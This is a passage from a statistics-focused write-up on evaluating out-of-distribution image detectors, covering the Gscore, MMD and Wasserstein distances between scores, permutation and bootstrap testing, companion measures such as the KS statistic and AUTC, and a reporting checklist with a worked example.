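Standardising each pair of samples separately changes the unit with every OOD dataset, which weakens the advantage of a fixed detector. The default method for preparing scores avoids this.

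### Estimating FPR95 from unlabelled images

A much larger experiment also kept the detector fixed. Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, wanted to predict how well a detector works on a mixture of ID and OOD images when nobody knows which is which. The best version of their indicator, the Gscore, works as follows:

1. Score some held-out ID images and fit a normal curve to their scores.
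2. Score the unlabelled test images. Treat those close to the centre of the curve as ID and the rest as OOD.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the scores of each group.
4. Compute (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² from the two means and standard deviations.

The paper calls the last quantity the Wasserstein distance, but it is the square of the W2 distance between two normal distributions, not W1. Doubling every score therefore quadruples it.

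Zhang and colleagues collected 200 image datasets, including satellite photographs, butterflies and medical scans. They mixed 150 of them, one at a time, with CIFAR-10 images and fitted a straight line from the Gscore to the true FPR95 or AUROC. They did this for four detectors: the top softmax probability, ODIN, the energy and the largest logit. The average absolute Pearson correlation was 0.971 with FPR95 and 0.852 with AUROC.

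They attribute the gap to the fact that FPR95 reflects the overlap at one threshold, while AUROC depends on the whole shape of both distributions. A curved relationship with AUROC probably contributes too. In a breakdown by measure, the Pearson correlation with AUROC was 0.842, while the rank correlation, which doesn't require a straight line, was 0.900. For FPR95 the two were almost equal in size, at 0.977 and 0.971.

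The remaining 50 datasets are the stronger test because they were not used to fit the line. The root-mean-square error was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points for FPR95, depending on the detector, and 3.6 to 4.1 points for AUROC. Individual errors can be larger. For ODIN on an additional set of medical images, the predicted FPR95 was 37.5%, but the actual value was 26.8%.

The Gscore is better understood as a tuned summary of the mixed scores than as an estimate of the distance between F and G, so these good results don't show that a Wasserstein distance between labelled samples would do equally well. Zhang and colleagues chose the cutoff in step 2 to make the line fit best on the 150 labelled datasets, and the best value was 0.99 on a scale where the centre of the curve is 1. If ID scores were normal, only the roughly 11% within 0.14 standard deviations of the centre would pass, and the "OOD" group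 would contain most of the ID images as well.

The choice of distance mattered less than the method for splitting the images. Replacing the squared W2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, changed the error for FPR95 only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.1 points. Splitting the scores into two clusters and using only the gap between the cluster centres raised the error to between 6.8 and 11.0 points.

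The correlation also depended on the ratio of ID to OOD images, staying high between 1:10 and 10:1 but dropping at more extreme ratios. When each of the 150 mixtures had a different size and ratio, the correlation fell to 0.832. The ratio matters because the labels are unknown. If ID images outnumber OOD images by 100 to 1, even a small share of misplaced ID images can outnumber the OOD images. With known labels, W1 and W2 don't depend on the ratio unless the scores have been standardised over both samples.

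The relationship also flattened for easy datasets. With photographs of clothing as ID, many OOD datasets had an FPR95 near 0 and an AUROC near 100%, and the Gscore kept rising after both had stopped changing. On CIFAR-10, the Gscore's correlation with the share of OOD images accepted fell from 0.977 at 95% ID acceptance to 0.746 at 60%, where the detector accepts few OOD images from any dataset.

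Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate line for each detector, so their high correlations do not show whether a detector with a larger Gscore is better than one with a smaller Gscore. They describe comparing many detectors on one fixed test set as a different problem and leave it to future work.

### Distances between images

In the 2017 paper on ODIN, Liang and colleagues computed the MMD between the images of CIFAR-100 and those of five OOD datasets, not between detector scores, and compared it with ODIN's detection error. This error is the average of the miss rates for the two kinds of image at the 95% threshold, which equals 2.5% plus half of FPR95. The five datasets came from LSUN, TinyImageNet and iSUN, and their images were either small crops of the originals or whole images shrunk to the same size. DenseNet and Wide ResNet are two image network architectures.

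| OOD images | MMD | Energy distance | Error, DenseNet | Error, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 0.43 | 2.31 | 11.3% | 22.3% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.41 | 2.25 | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 0.12 | 0.63 | 24.5% | 30.8% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 0.11 | 0.56 | 27.2% | 31.1% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 0.088 | 0.54 | 24.6% | 30.4% |

Liang and colleagues concluded that detection becomes harder as the images become more similar. The rank correlation between MMD and error is −0.8 for DenseNet and −0.7 for Wide ResNet. The energy distance gives the same values because it ranks the datasets in the same order. But nearly all the agreement comes from the difference between cropped and shrunk images. Among the three shrunk datasets, the one with the smallest MMD doesn't have the largest error on either network.

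They also trained networks on 80 of the 100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD. The MMD between these two sets of images was 0.057, the lowest of any pair, and the error was the highest, at 43.0% for DenseNet and 41.6% for Wide ResNet. This supports their conclusion, though the relationship is far from proportional. For the Wide ResNet trained on 80 classes, going from cropped LSUN to shrunk TinyImageNet cut the MMD from 0.43 to 0.095 but raised the error by only 1.7 points, from 25.2% to 26.9%. Going from shrunk TinyImageNet to the 20 held-out classes cut the MMD by much less, to 0.057, but raised the error by another 14.7 points.

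This MMD doesn't depend on the detector, so for CIFAR-100 and shrunk TinyImageNet it stays at 0.088 even though DenseNet's FPR95 is 82.2% with the top softmax probability and 44.3% with ODIN. Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN's settings on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, so the detector wasn't entirely fixed across datasets.

### Studies from 2026

Researchers still compare datasets this way, though usually on features from a large network instead of pixels. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, use features from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. They sort the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by combining MMD, the Fréchet distance (which uses the W2 formula for normal distributions) and two measures of closeness to the ID classes.

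With CIFAR-100 as ID, the cropped and shrunk versions of LSUN both fall in the middle group, although the MMD between pixels was almost four times as large for the cropped version. So the choice of features can matter more than the choice of distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use the groups to study how the best detector changes with the type of OOD data, and judge the detectors themselves by their errors.

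None of this replaces the comparison that Tonin and colleagues made possible between AUROC and both distances computed on scores. The closest recent study, *Detecting the Machine* (2026), also computes distances on features. It tests programs that recognise AI-written text, measuring how far each language model's text lies from the ChatGPT text used for training and how much AUROC drops on that model's text. All three distances in the study correlated negatively with the drop, although one would expect a larger drop for more distant models. For W2, the two rank correlations were −0.369 (p = 0.070) and −0.322 (p = 0.117). Neither is significant at the 5% level, so the data don't support the expected relationship or establish the opposite one.

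## Sampling error, companion measures and what to report

W1 and the biased MMD² are almost always above zero, even when both samples come from the same source. A reader who sees a W1 of 0.05 therefore needs to know what value chance alone would produce with samples of that size.

### How large a distance chance produces

Take n and m scores from one distribution F and compare their two cumulative curves. At a threshold t, the gap between the curves is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance F(t)(1 − F(t))(1/n + 1/m). The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding up these averages over all thresholds gives

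average W1 ≈ √(2/π) · √(1/n + 1/m) · ∫ √(F(t)(1 − F(t))) dt

For uniform scores between 0 and 1, the integral is π/8, so two samples of 100 scores each have an average W1 of about 0.044. For normal scores with standard deviation 1, the integral is about 1.61.

When both samples come from the same source, the biased estimate of MMD² averages (1 − a)(1/n + 1/m), where a is the average similarity of two scores from that source. With normal scores and σ = 1, a is 0.577. This average follows from the formula that links the biased and unbiased estimates.

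| Scores in each sample | Average W1 | Average biased MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.00085 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.00008 |

The size of the smaller sample largely determines these values. With 10,000 ID scores and only 100 OOD scores, the average W1 is still 0.13. A small OOD dataset can have a larger W1 than a large one just because it is small. Drawing the same number of scores from each dataset removes this effect.

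Subtracting these averages from every measured distance would be wrong. The sample W1 is never too low on average, but its upward bias shrinks as the distributions move apart. If every OOD score is above every ID score, W1 is the difference between the sample means, which is unbiased.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used independent splits of the reference data to measure how much two kernel distances vary by chance. A small shift of the mean changed the distances by 9 to 29 standard deviations of this variation, while a rotation at the same transport distance changed them by less than one standard deviation. They warn that duplicates in the data change such figures, so they base their conclusions on permutation tests.

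### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a distance as large as the observed one. If both samples come from the same source, the labels "ID" and "OOD" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should not systematically change the distance.

1. Compute the distance between the real ID and OOD scores.
2. Put all n + m scores in one list and shuffle it. Call the first n scores "ID" and the rest "OOD".
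3. Compute the distance between these two artificial samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and let b be the number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.
5. The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The added ones account for the real labelling, which is one of the possible shuffles. Without them, the p-value would be 0 whenever no shuffle reached the real distance, a mistake that *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns against. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) confirms that the formula is valid for independent random shuffles, though it can be slightly conservative. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

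There are 70 ways to label four of the eight scores in the first section's small sample as "ID". Six of these labellings, including the real one, give a W1 of 3 or more, so the p-value is 6/70, or 0.086. An AUROC of 0.906 from eight inputs is therefore compatible with a detector that can't separate the sources.

The same steps work for MMD, AUROC or the KS statistic, because permutation can calibrate any two-sample statistic, as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) notes. For MMD, either the biased or the unbiased estimate will do. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) uses the biased estimate with 2,000 shuffles, while Radzikowski and Modrzejewski use the unbiased one with 500.

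The treatment of the bandwidth depends on how it was chosen:

- A fixed σ, or one computed from separate ID data, stays the same in every round.
- A pooled median or mean also stays the same, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the pooled scores. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (2024) makes this point for all quantiles of the pairwise distances.
- A σ computed from the ID scores under test, or chosen to make MMD² large, depends on the labels. Recompute it after every shuffle, because otherwise the test finds differences far too often, as *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) explains.

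The same rules apply to the unit of the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of a separate ID sample needs no recomputing.

The shuffles are fast because W1 needs the pooled scores sorted only once and MMD needs the kernel values computed only once. If the test is still too slow, *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) offers a variant of MMD that needs no shuffling. The variant is hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power.

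### Bootstrap intervals

The permutation test shows whether a distance could be due to chance, but it doesn't show how precisely the data determine its size. The bootstrap estimates this precision by resampling the inputs:

1. Draw n scores from the ID sample with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Draw m scores from the OOD sample in the same way, without mixing the two.
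2. Compute AUROC, FPR95 and the distances on the new samples.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. For each measure, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 2,000 values as a 95% interval.

When comparing two detectors, it is best to resample inputs rather than scores, use the same resampled inputs for both, and compute an interval for the difference. If the inputs come in groups, such as several photographs of each patient, resampling should keep each group whole, because resampling inputs individually will usually make the interval too narrow.

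Here a pooled bandwidth does change from round to round, because the scores change. If the published σ came from a rule such as the pooled median, the rule should be rerun in every round so that the interval includes the uncertainty in σ. A σ that was fixed in advance keeps the same value in every round.

The interval for W1 can't replace the permutation test. W1 is positive in nearly every round, so its interval excludes zero even when both samples come from the same source.

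Bootstrapping also inflates MMD² when samples are small. Resampling creates duplicates, which have a similarity of 1 to each other and so raise the average similarity within each sample. Averaged over all possible resamples, the unbiased estimate equals the biased estimate on the original samples. For the small sample, the bootstrap values would therefore centre on 0.544 instead of 0.334. With thousands of scores in each sample, the shift is below 0.001. For small samples, a better interval is the original estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the bootstrap values, provided the estimate is well above what chance produces.

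### A tiny p-value doesn't mean good detection

With large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant. If ID and OOD scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and their means differ by 0.1, the AUROC is 0.528. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 94% of OOD inputs, so the detector is too weak to use. But with 10,000 scores in each sample, the difference between the sample means is typically about seven standard errors, and an ordinary test of the means would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹².

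A larger test set or more shuffles can also make the p-value smaller. With 9,999 shuffles instead of 999, the same useless detector could have a p-value of 0.0001 instead of 0.001.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that tests on real generative models had the same limitation. They compared models with their training data in twelve combinations of model and network features. With one exception, every test found a difference in every combination, so the results can't be used to rank the models. They state in their reporting protocol that rejecting equality doesn't measure quality, and that failing to reject it doesn't establish that two distributions are the same.

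The second warning matters when comparing training scores with held-out ID scores. A p-value of 0.4 doesn't show that the two are interchangeable, since the samples may be too small to reveal a difference. An equivalence test, the subject of *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), instead tests the null hypothesis that the distance is at least a stated margin. For detector scores, an interval for W1 that lies entirely below an acceptable distance, such as 0.1 ID standard deviations, serves much the same purpose.

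### Test inputs and training runs

All of these calculations treat the trained detector as fixed. Retraining the network with a different random seed changes every score, and resampling from one set of scores cannot show by how much.

Results can vary much more between training runs than they would from the choice of test images alone. For the kernel-PCA score with SVHN as the OOD dataset, Tonin and colleagues report a mean FPR95 of 28.6% over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 10.1 percentage points. With a fixed threshold and 10,000 OOD images, the standard error from the choice of images would be only about 0.45 points. An interval based on one run could therefore be narrow even if the next run's result were 10 points away.

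Variation between runs also limits how finely W1 can rank methods. On CIFAR-10, the classifier energy's mean W1 was 0.034 higher than kernel PCA's, with standard deviations of 0.072 and 0.104. If the runs are independent, the standard error of this difference is about 0.04, which is larger than the difference itself. The VAE's lead over the full energy is much larger, and variation between runs can't explain it.

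Estimating how much results vary between runs takes more than a few runs. Gao and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs in *GOOD*. If the results are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the reported value to six times it. With ten runs, the interval extends from 0.7 to 1.8 times the reported value.

Someone deploying one particular trained network needs the bootstrap interval, while someone comparing training methods needs the variation between runs, with each run scored separately on the same test inputs. Neither shows how much the result would change with other kinds of OOD input. If a detector was tested only on images of house numbers, adding more of those images or more training runs would provide no evidence about how well it detects X-rays.

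### Four companion measures

The next table gives the small sample's values for other measures that can help interpret W1 and MMD. Measures that need a histogram use bins of width 2.

| Measure | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KS statistic | Largest difference between detection rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold | 0.75 |
| Overlapping coefficient | Area that the two densities share | 0.25 |
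| KL divergence | Average logarithm of the ratio of ID to OOD density, over ID inputs | infinite |
| AUTC | Average of the two error rates over all thresholds | 0.286 |

The KS statistic, the largest value of |F − G|, measures how well the best single threshold could separate the two samples. It needs no bins, doesn't change under an increasing transformation of the scores, and is at least W1 divided by the range of the scores. The largest value of F − G also keeps the direction of the difference. Both values are slightly too high because the best threshold is chosen on the test scores.

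**The overlapping coefficient** also covers rules that use more than one threshold. Tonin and colleagues define it for two densities f and g as

η = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

The overlap η is 0 if the densities don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. One minus η is the total variation distance. For PCA on dSprites, η was 0.19, so some region of scores contains 81 percentage points more of one dataset than of the other. But PCA accepted 99.8% of the shapes at the 95% threshold, because that region isn't the whole range above the threshold. The full energy had an η of 0.24 even though it ranked the shapes the wrong way round, because η doesn't depend on which dataset scores higher either.

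Even so, η agreed with the detection measures about as well as the distances did, or better. Its rank correlation with AUROC across the six scores, counting a smaller overlap as better, was 0.89 on MNIST, 0.49 on dSprites, 0.94 on SVHN and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. MMD's correlation was higher only on CIFAR-10, at 1.00, and W1's was lower on all four datasets. η also agreed with FPR95 better than either distance did on every dataset, though its correlation on dSprites was only 0.09. A likely reason for the better agreement is that η doesn't depend on the unit of the scores. Six scores are too few to establish a general advantage.

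η has the weakness of requiring estimates of both densities, which depend on the bins or the smoothing. With 20 equally filled bins, two samples of 100 scores from the same source overlap by only about 0.75 on average, and two samples of 10,000 scores overlap by about 0.98.

**The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how much evidence a score provides, on average, about which source the input came from. For histograms with ID shares pᵢ and OOD shares qᵢ, it is

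KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Swapping the two samples usually changes the divergence, so a paper has to state the order. A bigger problem is that the divergence is infinite if even one bin has ID scores but no OOD scores, and good detectors produce many such bins. Papers usually fix this by adding a small number to every count, but the result then depends on that number. For the small sample, adding 1 to each count gives a divergence of 0.34, while adding 0.01 gives 2.96.

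Gao and colleagues use KL divergence inside a detector to compare the feature distances of a whole test set with those of held-out ID images. The larger the divergence, the more weight they give to feature distance over energy, so an image's score depends on the other images in the test set. This use requires only a rough measure of how unusual the whole set is, which is less demanding than ranking good detectors in a table.

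**AUTC** requires scores between 0 and 1. The areas under the two error curves, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues average, have a simple meaning. The false-alarm rate at t is 1 − F(t), and its area is the mean ID score. The miss rate is G(t), and its area is 1 minus the mean OOD score. With Δ as the OOD mean minus the ID mean,

AUTC = (1 − Δ)/2

If F and G don't cross and the OOD scores are the higher ones, Δ equals W1, so AUTC is (1 − W1)/2.

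The published figures confirm this. For ODIN on the reduced ImageNet set, the two areas are 45.17% and 21.97%, so the mean scores are 0.4517 and 0.7803. Subtracting their difference from 1 and halving the result gives 0.3357, the AUTC in the paper. Two detectors with the same mean scores therefore have the same AUTC, however much the two samples' scores overlap. In the paper's simulations, a detector with an AUROC of 100% has an AUTC of 42.7%, which is worse than the 32.4% of a detector with an AUROC of 84.7%.

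Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting both areas as well as their average, because false alarms and misses can differ in severity. The two mean scores give the same information in a more familiar form.

### What to report

The following procedure starts from scores prepared with the default recipe.

1. Plot the ID and OOD histograms on a common axis with the same bins, each as a share of its own sample. Mark the threshold, and state how many scores lie outside the plot.
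2. Give AUROC and FPR95 first, and state that ID is the positive class for FPR95. Set the threshold without using the OOD test data and keep it the same for all OOD datasets, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues advise. Add the share of OOD inputs accepted at 90% and 99% ID acceptance.
3. Give Δ with its sign, then W1, both in ID standard deviations, along with the divisor and any transformation of the scores.
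4. Give MMD² with the kernel formula, the bandwidth rule and the resulting σ. The formula matters because, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* points out, multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant. State whether the estimate is biased and whether the number is squared. Some papers call the biased estimate a V-statistic and the unbiased one a U-statistic, the terms used by Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*.
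5. State the number of ID scores, OOD scores and training runs.
6. Give bootstrap intervals for variation over test inputs and, separately, the standard deviation over training runs.
7. Compute the same measures between two held-out ID samples as a baseline.
8. Add a p-value only if it is in doubt whether the distributions differ at all, and state the number of shuffles.

### A filled-in example

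In this made-up example, an energy detector's scores are normally distributed, with mean −12 and standard deviation 2.5 for ID data and mean −7 and standard deviation 5 for OOD data. The unit, 2.5, and the threshold, −7.89, come from one part of the held-out ID data. The comparison uses 5,000 other ID scores and 5,000 OOD scores from one trained network. The values in the table are exact for these distributions, and large-sample formulas replace the bootstrap. The last column gives the average result for two ID samples of 5,000.

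| Measure | Value | 95% interval | ID against ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.814 | 0.806 to 0.823 | 0.50 |
| FPR95 | 0.430 | 0.416 to 0.443 | 0.95 |
| Δ, in ID standard deviations | +2.00 | 1.94 to 2.06 | 0 |
| W1, in ID standard deviations | 2.02 | 1.96 to 2.08 | 0.026 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel, σ = 1, unbiased | 0.326 | 0.308 to 0.343 | 0 |
| KS statistic | 0.541 | 0.525 to 0.556 | 0.017 |

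The detector accepts 36% of OOD inputs when it accepts 90% of ID inputs, and 56% when it accepts 99%. With bandwidths of 0.5, 2, 4 and 8, MMD² is 0.209, 0.326, 0.172 and 0.056, respectively. The intervals are for a fixed unit, threshold and bandwidth. They come from a single training run, so they don't show how much another run would differ.

W1 is almost 80 times its baseline, so the distributions certainly differ. Δ is positive and nearly equal to W1, so the score has the right direction and F and G barely cross. But the detector still misses 43% of OOD inputs because their scores are so widely spread, as the histograms would show. Sixteen percent of the OOD scores lie below the ID mean, so even a threshold that rejected half of all ID inputs would miss those.

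If the OOD scores kept the same mean but their spread shrank to that of the ID scores, W1 would be almost unchanged at 2.00, but AUROC would rise to 0.921, FPR95 would fall to 0.361, and MMD² would rise to 0.562.
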